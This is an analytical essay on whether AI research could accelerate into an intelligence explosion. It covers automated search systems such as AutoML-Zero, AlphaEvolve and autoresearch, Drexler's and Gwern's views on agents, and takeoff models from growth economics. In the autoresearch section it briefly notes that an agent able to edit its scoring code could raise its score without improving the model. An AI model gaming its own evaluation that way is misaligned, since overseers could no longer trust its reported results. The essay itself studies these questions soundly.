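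This argument is strong against an AI that only thinks about itself, without outside evidence, but weaker against one that does research. We can't infer from the limits on accuracy and speed how far current systems are from reaching them, and the chess programs suggest that the distance can be large. In machine learning, a model's design and training method act much like a prior, and researchers improve both by running experiments. Although a system can't choose a better prior for itself without evidence, it can use evidence from experiments to choose one for its successor.

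Chips can also produce some of the data. Hutter notes that a program can learn perfect tic-tac-toe by playing against itself. Similarly, an AI developer's training runs produce data on which training methods work. Der Spiegel (2026) still described AI models as having improved only with external input, such as training data, so Benthall's point still applies. For AI research, though, the point is mostly about compute for experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, researchers can get data on training methods faster only by designing experiments that need less compute or by choosing better ones.

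### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines will reach human-level intelligence, but objects to the assumption that growth will then keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Rapid growth often stops. A 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad therefore wants strong evidence before believing in an intelligence explosion, and doesn't find it in Chalmers or Bostrom.

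One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep up Moore's law rose eighteenfold. This contradicts Bostrom's assumption that the effort was constant, and he concludes that recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) was rising.

That conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. With a doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so each one took only about 14% more research than the last. If I is the number of transistors on a chip, each doubling also added twice as many transistors as the one before, so R, the research effort per added transistor, fell roughly as I^(−0.8). Adding 14% more research per doubling to Yudkowsky's 1996 sum raises the time to infinity from 4 years to about 4.7. Ideas getting harder to find at that rate would therefore hardly delay a speed explosion, provided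 that factories and experiments kept up.

Thorstad's stronger point is that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in performance.

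Whether growth counts as linear depends partly on the scale, as with Hutter's chess program. On the usual chess scale, each 400-point increase in rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the odds rise exponentially when the rating rises linearly. But the odds aren't obviously a better measure of intelligence than the rating. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant quantity is how much AI research a system gets done.

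Suppose each doubling of hardware needs 1.14 times as much research as the last, and let n be the number of doublings so far. If extra compute only improves the quality of the research, and each doubling adds the same amount, the pace of progress is proportional to n/1.14ⁿ, which peaks after seven or eight doublings and then declines. If the compute instead makes equally good researchers run faster, the pace is proportional to 2ⁿ/1.14ⁿ and keeps rising. Thorstad's evidence therefore counts heavily against an explosion in which added hardware makes each mind smarter. It counts much less against one driven by speed, though the researchers in that case might never get any smarter.

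Bottlenecks are a greater problem for a speed explosion. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent would invest in whatever was holding it back. He also pointed out that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that researchers' thinking limits their progress more than their equipment does. But astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast might not help them. AI research that has to wait for chips looks more like astronomy. Yudkowsky admitted that building new equipment takes longer than writing new code, so even good investment might not remove the delay.

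Thorstad also questions the link between intelligence and design. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. A fairly small difference in ability, he argued, allowed Turing to design a computer while the average human designed nothing important. This is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

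Chalmers can answer part of this by talking only about design ability instead of intelligence. The thesis would then be that better designers build machines that are proportionately better designers. But Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so Turing's case can't support that version. Evidence would have to come from AI systems that do AI research, and in 2010 none were good enough to provide it.

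## 2016 onwards: whether search or a network of services can replace a directing agent

By the late 2010s, programs could search for better neural network designs. Some researchers concluded that AI research might not need a single brilliant designer of the kind Good had imagined. A large enough search might do the designer's work, or many limited programs might share it.

### Replacing human insight with search

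*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have won in the end. When researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, it helps for a while, but then the gains stop and a simpler method with far more compute overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search instead of human chess strategy. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving however much compute is added.

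In all these cases, compute replaced knowledge about chess or speech, but people still directed the research. They chose the goal, had an obvious score such as games won, and invented the search and learning methods. Sutton wants researchers to keep building "meta-methods" that make discoveries on their own, and finding a better meta-method is itself AI research.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed automating that step too. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would search for a neural network's structure, its learning rules and the environments in which it learns. Clune's evidence included the history of computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones from about 2012, and by 2019 an automated search had found the best network design for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Partly because an AI-GA could easily make use of more compute, Clune thought it would probably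 reach general AI before human engineers did, but was highly uncertain.

The environments are the hardest part, because the program that generates them needs its own score. Rewarding it for producing intelligent learners fails, which Clune illustrates with a borrowed example. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, since they would all score zero. A score can also reward the wrong work. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for slightly faster ways to heat food would probably not have led to it.

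The number of tries a search needs depends heavily on whether the score rewards partial progress. Suppose a program needs ten correct instructions, with 100 options for each. If the score stays at zero until all ten are right, random search needs about 10²⁰ tries. If the score rises with each correct instruction, a search can find them one at a time in at most 1,000 tries. An eleventh instruction adds at most 100 tries to the step-by-step search but multiplies the tries random search needs by 100. The stock of chips, growing 3.3-fold a year, would take nearly four years to grow 100-fold.

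### What evolution cost

Clune's other evidence, which Yudkowsky had also cited, is that search has already produced general intelligence once, through natural selection, though Clune adds that this took "unfathomable amounts of computation". In a 2020 report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that amount. It was the largest of several biological quantities that Cotra used as guesses at the compute needed to train transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons.

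The estimate is the product of three rough figures. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, most of them tiny, and that their nervous systems performed on average about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a nematode worm's. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to a few times 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra's median was about 10⁴¹.

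By comparison, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and evolution used about 20 trillion times as much. At the same growth rate, a single training run would match evolution's total in about 19 years. Ten million H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would need more than 300 billion years to perform that many operations.

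The figure could easily be too low. It includes the computation done by nervous systems, as Ahuja and Schmidt note in a 2023 review of the estimate, but not the computation needed to simulate the bodies and surroundings that the animals needed to live, compete and die. Evolution may also have been lucky. Any species that can make this estimate lives on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so it can infer little from its own existence about how often a search of this size succeeds.

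The figure is also probably much too high for a search that people design, because natural selection wasn't aiming at intelligence and most of the computation took place in worms. Cotra allowed for better algorithms to reduce the requirement by a factor of 100,000, to about 10³⁶, by 2100. That is still 200 million times the likely size of a 2026 run. A search could need even less computation if a person or program found a much better way to run it, but that person or program would then be directing the search. Near-blind search therefore looks hopeless on any stock of chips expected soon, but the estimate doesn't rule out search in general.

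### Search programs and their scores

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an experiment at Google, came about as close to evolution as AI research has. It evolved complete learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The search could fill these parts using any of 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, which included no derivatives or machine learning concepts. In each cycle, it picked a few programs at random, copied the best one, usually changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program in the population.

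Real and colleagues first measured how rare good algorithms are. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, random search found only one acceptable algorithm in 10⁷, and selection was five times as efficient. The gap widened on harder problems until random search found nothing. Selection could still rediscover a two-layer neural network, including backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. But Real and colleagues had helped it considerably by generating the data with a neural network and limiting the search to the operations that such a network needs.

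In a freer experiment, the programs had to tell apart pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The search ran 10,000 parallel processes for five days, enough at the stated speed to test roughly 10¹³ candidate algorithms. The best one reached 84.06% accuracy on unseen images, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by hand and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The search found several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the input, but it could not have found convolution, which most image-recognition networks relied on at the time, because the available operations couldn't express it.

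People therefore had less influence over this search than over most, but they still chose the tasks, the score, the operations and the three-part structure. Such choices can save a lot of compute. Real and colleagues note that better search spaces (the sets of designs a search may consider) had cut the number of graphics chips needed for comparable searches for network designs from hundreds to one in two years. In search spaces that experts had filled with good designs, random search often did almost as well as more advanced methods, so the experts had supplied most of the direction by choosing what to search.

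AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to programs instead of making them at random. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones and scores the results with an evaluator, which the user typically provides. The user also writes a description of the problem and a first program, usually a naive solution. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a human programmer also supplies expert instructions, initial code and the evaluator.

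The language model's guesses are far better than random changes because it has learned from a huge amount of human code and mathematics. People can still take a long time to get the evaluator right. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Many of these became clear only when early results came in. The experts were therefore still judging results and redirecting the search, but by rewriting the specification instead of the program.

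*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design as things AlphaEvolve has improved. Google DeepMind reported that the scheduling improvement recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut 1% from the training time of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. This is a feedback loop from an AI system to its own development, though a weak one so far. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 gains of that size.

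The results don't seem to depend on one company's private models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and it performed well with models that anyone can download. But someone had already written the problem and the scoring method for each benchmark.

Karpathy's autoresearch applies a similar idea to AI research. The agent may edit only the training script, which already contains a complete language model and a working training procedure. Karpathy put the data preparation and scoring code in a separate file that the agent must not change, since it could otherwise improve its score without improving the model. A person revises the agent's instructions, which are in a third file. In a two-day run described in Fortune (2026), the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training.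 Together, these changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster.

| | AutoML-Zero | AlphaEvolve | autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Researchers: tell image classes apart | User: any problem with a checkable answer | Karpathy: train a small language model better |
| Score | Researchers: accuracy on sample tasks | User: an evaluator program | Karpathy: prediction error after five minutes of training |
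| Starting program | Empty | User: usually a naive solution | Karpathy: a complete training script |
| Source of changes | Random edits | Language models | An agent built on a language model |
| Stopping rule | Researchers: five days | User: how long to run it | Karpathy: stopped after two days |
| Measured gain | 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a hand-designed network | 1% off Gemini's training time | 11% faster training of a larger model |

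Autoresearch has no built-in stopping rule. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ's description of the instructions, the loop "runs forever", so a person has to decide when more experiments are no longer worth the compute.

In all three systems, people wrote down in advance how to judge candidates instead of judging each one themselves. This saves an enormous amount of human work, since one scoring rule can judge 700 experiments or 10¹³ programs, but any mistake in the rule affects every decision. Karpathy's score, for example, favours changes that help within five minutes. A change that slows the start of training and helps only after a month would score badly, however valuable it was. The 20 changes did also work on a larger model, which is encouraging, but somebody had to think of testing that.

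Autoresearch also isn't a self-improvement loop, because the small model it trains is not the one that proposes the changes. If it were, and every batch of 700 experiments made the next batch 11% faster, the batches would take 2 days, 1.8 days, 1.62 days and so on, and infinitely many would fit into about 20 days. If each batch instead brought half the percentage gain of the one before, all the batches together would make training only about 24% faster. A single two-day run can't distinguish these cases, but Ji and Ding found falling success rates in similar loops, which makes the second case more plausible for a search that keeps the same score and starting point. A new score or starting point might restore the gains, but somebody would have to choose it.

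### Many services or one agent

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that AI could improve AI explosively fast but denied that this requires a self-improving agent. AI research consists of many different tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network structures and designing chips. If AI can automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and no single system has to do them all. Better tools then help build the next tools. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, in which each service does a limited job and developing new services is also a service.

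Drexler's case is stronger than Sutton's because it covers the whole research process and doesn't rely on one score. He also argues that combining everything in one agent would make the job harder, because separate parts are easier to test and replace, and a central development service can learn from the combined experience of thousands of deployed systems.

Research would still be directed without a single agent in charge. Drexler distinguishes taking part in the research loop from guiding it by "setting objectives and assessing results", and expects people to keep guiding it. Some of the services would also manage research and allocate resources to productive work. In 2019, he wrote that defining new search spaces and finding fundamental innovations would depend on human insight "for some time to come". If a directing agent can be a group, a network of this kind is one, even if no part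 of it has a plan for the whole.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. Its author had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task. Today, one model can write the code, propose the experiments and grade the results. Developers can still give each copy a limited job, so the organisation Drexler described remains possible. But the parts would be much less independent than he expected, and a mistake in the shared model could affect both the proposals and the checks on them.

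The main argument for agents dates from 2016, when the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen first published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay, later extended, compares a tool AI, which only answers questions, with an agent AI, which also acts. Gwern argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each part of a problem. More data of the same kind may add almost nothing. If a robot arm moves at random, for instance, even a huge number of recordings will probably contain no successful grip to learn from.

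Gwern cites a theoretical result on how much a learner can gain by choosing its own examples. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "low" or "high", and the learner has to find the point where the label changes. A passive learner, which sees labels for randomly chosen numbers, needs about 1,000 labels to find the point to within 0.001. An active learner, which always asks about the middle of the remaining range, needs 10. To find it to within one millionth, they need about 1,000,000 and 20. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/ε for the passive learner, where ε is the acceptable error, but grows only with log(1/ε) for the active learner. So, at least in a problem this simple, good choices can replace any amount of extra compute.

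A few lines of code can pick the midpoint of a range, though, and they aren't an agent with plans. The example is much better evidence that direction helps than that an agent must provide it. Whether AI research could also be directed without an agent depends on whether it has a similarly simple rule for choosing good experiments. Nobody has found one that works across the whole field. A researcher usually doesn't know the full set of possible answers, and so can't find its midpoint.

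Gwern also argues that an agent can never do worse than a tool, since it can always choose not to act. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. Large language models are a partial counterexample to the broader claim, because they learned most of what they know by predicting a fixed collection of text that they didn't choose. But that text was far from random, since people had written it for their own purposes and developers had filtered it.

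Gwern and Drexler disagree more directly about speed. Gwern expects competition to push people out of the research loop, because slow human decisions become the bottleneck once the other steps speed up. Drexler answers that people can guide research by setting objectives and assessing results, without holding up each step. This works as long as the objectives stay good between reviews. A faster loop can waste more compute on a bad objective before anyone notices.

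Human guidance may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, then mainly chose among the moves the programs suggested, and from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes. The rules of chess supplied the goal and the score, so the example shows that machines can take over every choice within a fixed problem, but not when they could choose the problem.

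### Societies of agents

Hanson argued in 2008 that a whole economy, not one machine, would drive any acceleration. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026), by three researchers affiliated with Google, applies a similar idea to AI agents. It argues that the usual picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand their role in the economy.

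They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with many more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results, and any copy could do the same. Developers would therefore have to put as much effort into rules and institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

Their most concrete evidence comes from inside single models. In an earlier study by two of them and colleagues, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate among several points of view while working on a problem, and strengthening this debate improved their accuracy. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but they did so more when training rewarded only correct answers. This fits Sutton's argument, since learning found a useful way to think that nobody had built in. But it gives some reason to doubt the claim that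 intelligence must be spread over many agents, because one model can apparently hold the whole debate. Rewarding correct answers also required problems whose answers somebody could check.

Evidence from groups of separate agents is less favourable so far. In *rTaste*, teams built on one model proposed experiments no better on average than a single agent. Evans and colleagues could reply that those teams lacked the specialisation and organised disagreement that make human groups effective. That may be right, but then extra agents help only when they are well organised, and someone has to design that organisation or some process has to select it. Evans and colleagues mention courts and markets as models for it. A market can direct research without a planner, because prices determine who gets the chips, but its participants still have to judge which projects are worth paying for.

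Evans and colleagues also say that "the intelligence explosion is already here", in the debates inside reasoning models and in people's daily work with AI. They use the term to mean a change in how intelligence is organised, which could happen at any speed. A self-reinforcing rise in capability would require a society of agents to get faster at improving itself as it grew, and they don't estimate whether it would.

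## 1995 to 2023: takeoff models built from growth economics

Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find comes from growth economics, and so does the equation behind most recent takeoff models. Several growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised economies and proposed a modified model. His model describes whole economies, but its equation for research progress needs little change to describe AI.

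### Jones's law

With A as algorithmic efficiency, Jones's law is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, which is roughly the number of researchers in a company where they are all human. The constant δ is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β, which is above 0, means that ideas get harder to find as A rises.

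Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If L is constant, this rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, a team that needs one year for the first doubling needs two years for the third and nearly 23 for the tenth. Steady growth requires a growing team. If L grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, which is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

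The earlier singularity models fit the same law. Solomonoff in effect assumed λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. In Yudkowsky's sum of halving times, λ is also 1, and β is log₂k, where each doubling needs k times as much research as the one before.

### Turning chips into researchers

Now let AI do all the research. If C is the compute available for running AI workers, the amount of research labour is L = CA, because an algorithm that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many workers. Jones's law becomes

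dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. For a fixed C, growth is singular when p is above 1, or equivalently when λ is greater than β. Better algorithms then add workers faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

In the next table, the first doubling always takes one year and λ is 0.6.

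| β | Ten doublings with AI workers on fixed chips | Ten doublings with a constant human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7 years (infinitely many take 5.3) | 30 years |
| 0.6 | 10 years | 122 years |
| 0.9 | 30 years | 590 years |

Doubling the chips would cut every time in the middle column by about a third, but it would not change which row explodes. C affects the speed of the process, while λ and β determine whether it accelerates. (Later papers estimate the ratio λ/β as the returns to research, r, with values from 0.4 to 3.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).)

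In the substitution L = CA, A measures the compute needed to train a model. The substitution therefore assumes that better training methods also reduce the compute needed to run one. They often do, but training and running efficiency need not improve at the same rate.

It also assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher equal a strong one. A worker a tenth as productive counts as a tenth of a worker, and ten times the chips make up the difference. Duplicated work makes extra copies less useful, but each one still adds something. With λ = 0.6, a thousand copies work 63 times as fast as one. In this model, enough copies can solve any problem. The lack of a team advantage in *rTaste* suggests that λ could be close to zero for choosing experiments, even if it is much higher for running them.

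Finally, the substitution treats direction like any other labour. L combines writing code, designing experiments and deciding what to work on into a single number, so each extra chip also adds a share of good judgement. Better judgement could enter through δ, but δ is constant here, and only the models published from December 2025 onwards give skill its own term. Because the equation assumes that every unit of compute supplies a directing agent, it can't show that compute makes one unnecessary.

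Forethought calls this kind of model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, not just more efficient. That seems right for AI that can already do the whole job. If the copies can't choose good problems, the model could easily be too optimistic.

### Tasks that still need people

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow for AI that can do only part of the research. They divide research into many tasks, such as analysing data or sequencing genomes. Machines do a share m of the tasks and people do the rest. If K is the amount of machine labour and S the number of human researchers, the total research input is

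R = [m(K/m)^ρ + (1−m)(S/(1−m))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and R replaces L in Jones's law. K/m is the machine labour on each automated task, and S/(1−m) is the human labour on each remaining task.

When σ is below 1, no amount of progress on some tasks can fully make up for a shortage on the others. As K grows without limit, R approaches a ceiling of S/(1−m)^(1/(1−σ)). Aghion and colleagues write that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

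Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers direct the research, and AI takes over the work of the other 900. The formula assumes that all 1,000 can now direct. If the 900 have no talent for directing, the ceiling is much lower, because its exponent is σ/(1−σ) instead of 1/(1−σ).

| σ | Maximum research input if all 1,000 can direct | Maximum if only the original 100 can |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 times the original | No gain |
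| 1/2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 2/3 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

These ceilings can be very high, so an enormous one-off acceleration is possible even with a human bottleneck. But once research input reaches the ceiling, L is effectively constant again, and by Jones's law the growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find. The acceleration can sustain itself only if AI takes over the remaining tasks too. Cunningham and colleagues give AI's lack of taste as an example of why people could still be needed.

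Other values of σ change the answer completely. If σ = 1, the shortage of human labour slows research but sets no ceiling. With K = CA, growth on fixed chips is singular when λm is greater than β, so with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, AI would need to do just over half the tasks. Aghion and colleagues derive a similar result for a whole economy. (Their published proof contained an error, but Phil Trammell supplied a correct one.)

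If σ is above 1, human researchers aren't necessary, and accumulating machines produces explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even if AI never learns another task. This is the clearest case in the growth literature where compute alone would be enough. Aghion and colleagues treat this implication as one reason to assume σ is below 1. They also point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated. That is good evidence against easy substitution in the past, when machines did few research tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most of them.

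In a middle case, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of people then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and A can grow exponentially without the human staff growing. The growth of A therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation, which is set outside the model.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson modelled the pace of automation as dependent on compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work within a year. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according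 to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The model repeats four steps.

1. *Investment.* Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's chips in the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. World spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the human input to software research grows by 25% a year.
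2. *Effective compute.* The model multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the operations each dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. Laws like Jones's govern the last two factors. A doubling of cumulative research buys about five doublings of operations per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.
3. *Tasks automated.* A training run equivalent to 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. At 10³⁶, AI can do all of them.
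4. *Feedback.* AI does its share of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Faster research improves algorithms and chips, and a richer economy buys more chips, which raises effective compute in the next round.

The fourth step uses a task model like that of Aghion and colleagues, with σ = 2/3. Automating half the tasks at least doubles research input, because people can concentrate on the other half. With unlimited AI workers, research input rises eightfold, which is the maximum. Automating three quarters of the tasks multiplies research input by between 4 and 64. Software research also needs compute for experiments, which neither people nor AI workers can replace.

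The 10,000-fold gap in the third step is one of the least certain inputs. Davidson thought anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold was plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which implies a gap of about 100,000-fold. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, so, "extrapolating heroically", one ten times as large would gain about 120. Training a model ten times as large might take 100 times the compute. The brain comparison is especially weak for research direction, because a person's judgement tends to rise with their other abilities, while an AI can be superhuman at arithmetic and still be poor at choosing a problem.

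These were his forecasts in 2023:

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple version, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, AI also contributes | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

In the simulations, a tenth of takeoffs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043, or 2033 with a lower estimate of the training compute required (around 10³¹ operations).

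Some of the inputs already look dated. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, an assumption he called conservative. The GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a much faster rate, with a doubling about every nine months, though progress on the largest models may have been slower.

The simple version of the model also gives a rough estimate of what more computing power could do by itself. Effective compute grows about threefold a year and takes eight years to rise 10,000-fold. If algorithms stopped improving, growth in spending and better chips would still produce the same increase in about 11 years. People would have to keep designing the chips, but nobody would need a new idea about AI. This is the "more training" version of compute alone, and it works in the model only under the assumption that enough effective compute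 produces every cognitive ability.

### A delay in learning to direct

Davidson's model has no separate variable for the ability to direct research, so AI in the model acquires it automatically by the time effective compute reaches 10³⁶ operations. This ability doesn't have to belong to a single agent, and Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* says the framework fits most naturally with Drexler's picture of many specialised services.

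Under the threshold's definition, people still supply some direction. The claim that 10³⁶ operations would be enough with 2020 algorithms means that experts could succeed given two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design the training run.

In Davidson's model, AI can also compensate for weaker training by thinking for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the language model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that similar methods might reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But these methods require a way to recognise the best answer. Recognising the best research direction may take months of experiments, so extra thinking would probably help less there.

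Davidson's framework gives another reason to expect the ability to direct research to arrive late. He considered whether tasks with slow feedback need much more training compute, because the model has to work for longer before it learns whether it did well. Going from ten seconds of work per training example to a month could require about 100,000 times as much compute. He gave this argument little weight, but feedback on the choice of a research programme is slow.

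Suppose that AI learns every other research task on schedule but can't direct research until effective compute reaches 10³⁸ operations, 100 times the original threshold. The early part of the takeoff would hardly change, because people direct much of the research at that stage in the original model too. Near 10³⁶ operations, human labour stops limiting research in the original model, and progress speeds up sharply. With the delay, research instead approaches the ceiling set by the human directors. Progress is then much faster than before AI, but it stops accelerating until AI can direct research.

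The length of this pause depends on σ and on how many people can direct research well. With human investment alone, effective compute eventually grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take five years. If AI's help with the other tasks made it grow five times as fast, the pause would last one year. At Davidson's σ of 2/3, the pause could be short even if people kept a tenth of the tasks. If σ were close to 0 and only the existing directors had the necessary judgement, AI would add almost nothing, and the pause would last nearly five years. If no amount of effective compute gave AI the ability to direct research, AI would never remove the ceiling, and further progress would depend on human directors and on growth in chips and spending.

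The same lag between skills could also arise if AI learned the other tasks earlier and the threshold for directing stayed at 10³⁶. Takeoff would again be slower, because it would start sooner and have a wider gap to cover. But Davidson found that widening the gap while keeping the final threshold fixed makes full automation arrive sooner, because weaker AI systems have more time to speed up the research. AI that could do everything except direct research might therefore help produce AI that can direct it sooner.

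## 2025: whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson's 2023 model let chips, spending and algorithms grow together, so new hardware could account for much of a fast takeoff in it. In 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether AI progress would speed up or slow down if the stock of chips stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research. Their report for Forethought assumes AI that can formulate research questions and design experiments as well as write code, so every copy can direct research from the start.

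### Estimates of the returns to research

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, AI workers write papers that make algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can run more workers. The model uses the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's sum of halving times, but with months instead of years. Progress explodes within eight months if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and slows down if each takes three times as many.

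Eth and Davidson reduce this to one number, the returns to research, r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. In Jones's law, r = λ/β, so the condition for singular growth on fixed chips (λ greater than β) becomes r greater than 1. In the toy cases, r is about 1.7 and 0.63.

Researchers can estimate r now, while people still do the work, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, across algorithms of all kinds, efficiency on large problems has improved by a median of 28% a year. Research effort, as measured by American programming jobs and computer science degrees, grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson also use five estimates from Epoch AI that are more careful than this one.

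| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant, but the 90% range for r there is 0.8 to 2.4, so it could be above or below 1. They then raise the estimate to roughly 1 to 4, because these figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Finally, they lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because the researchers who made the past improvements had more compute for experiments every year and might have found much less with the same effort on a fixed stock of chips.

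People directed the research in all these fields, so the estimates measure how well growing research communities, including the people who chose the problems, turned extra effort into better algorithms. The estimates apply to AI only if extra AI workers bring good judgement in the same proportion as extra human researchers did. If AI could only run experiments, a fixed group of human directors would limit research input, as in the task model of Aghion and colleagues, and an r of 2 would no longer imply an explosion.

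Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Eth and Davidson find that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r = 3 and the same first doubling, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

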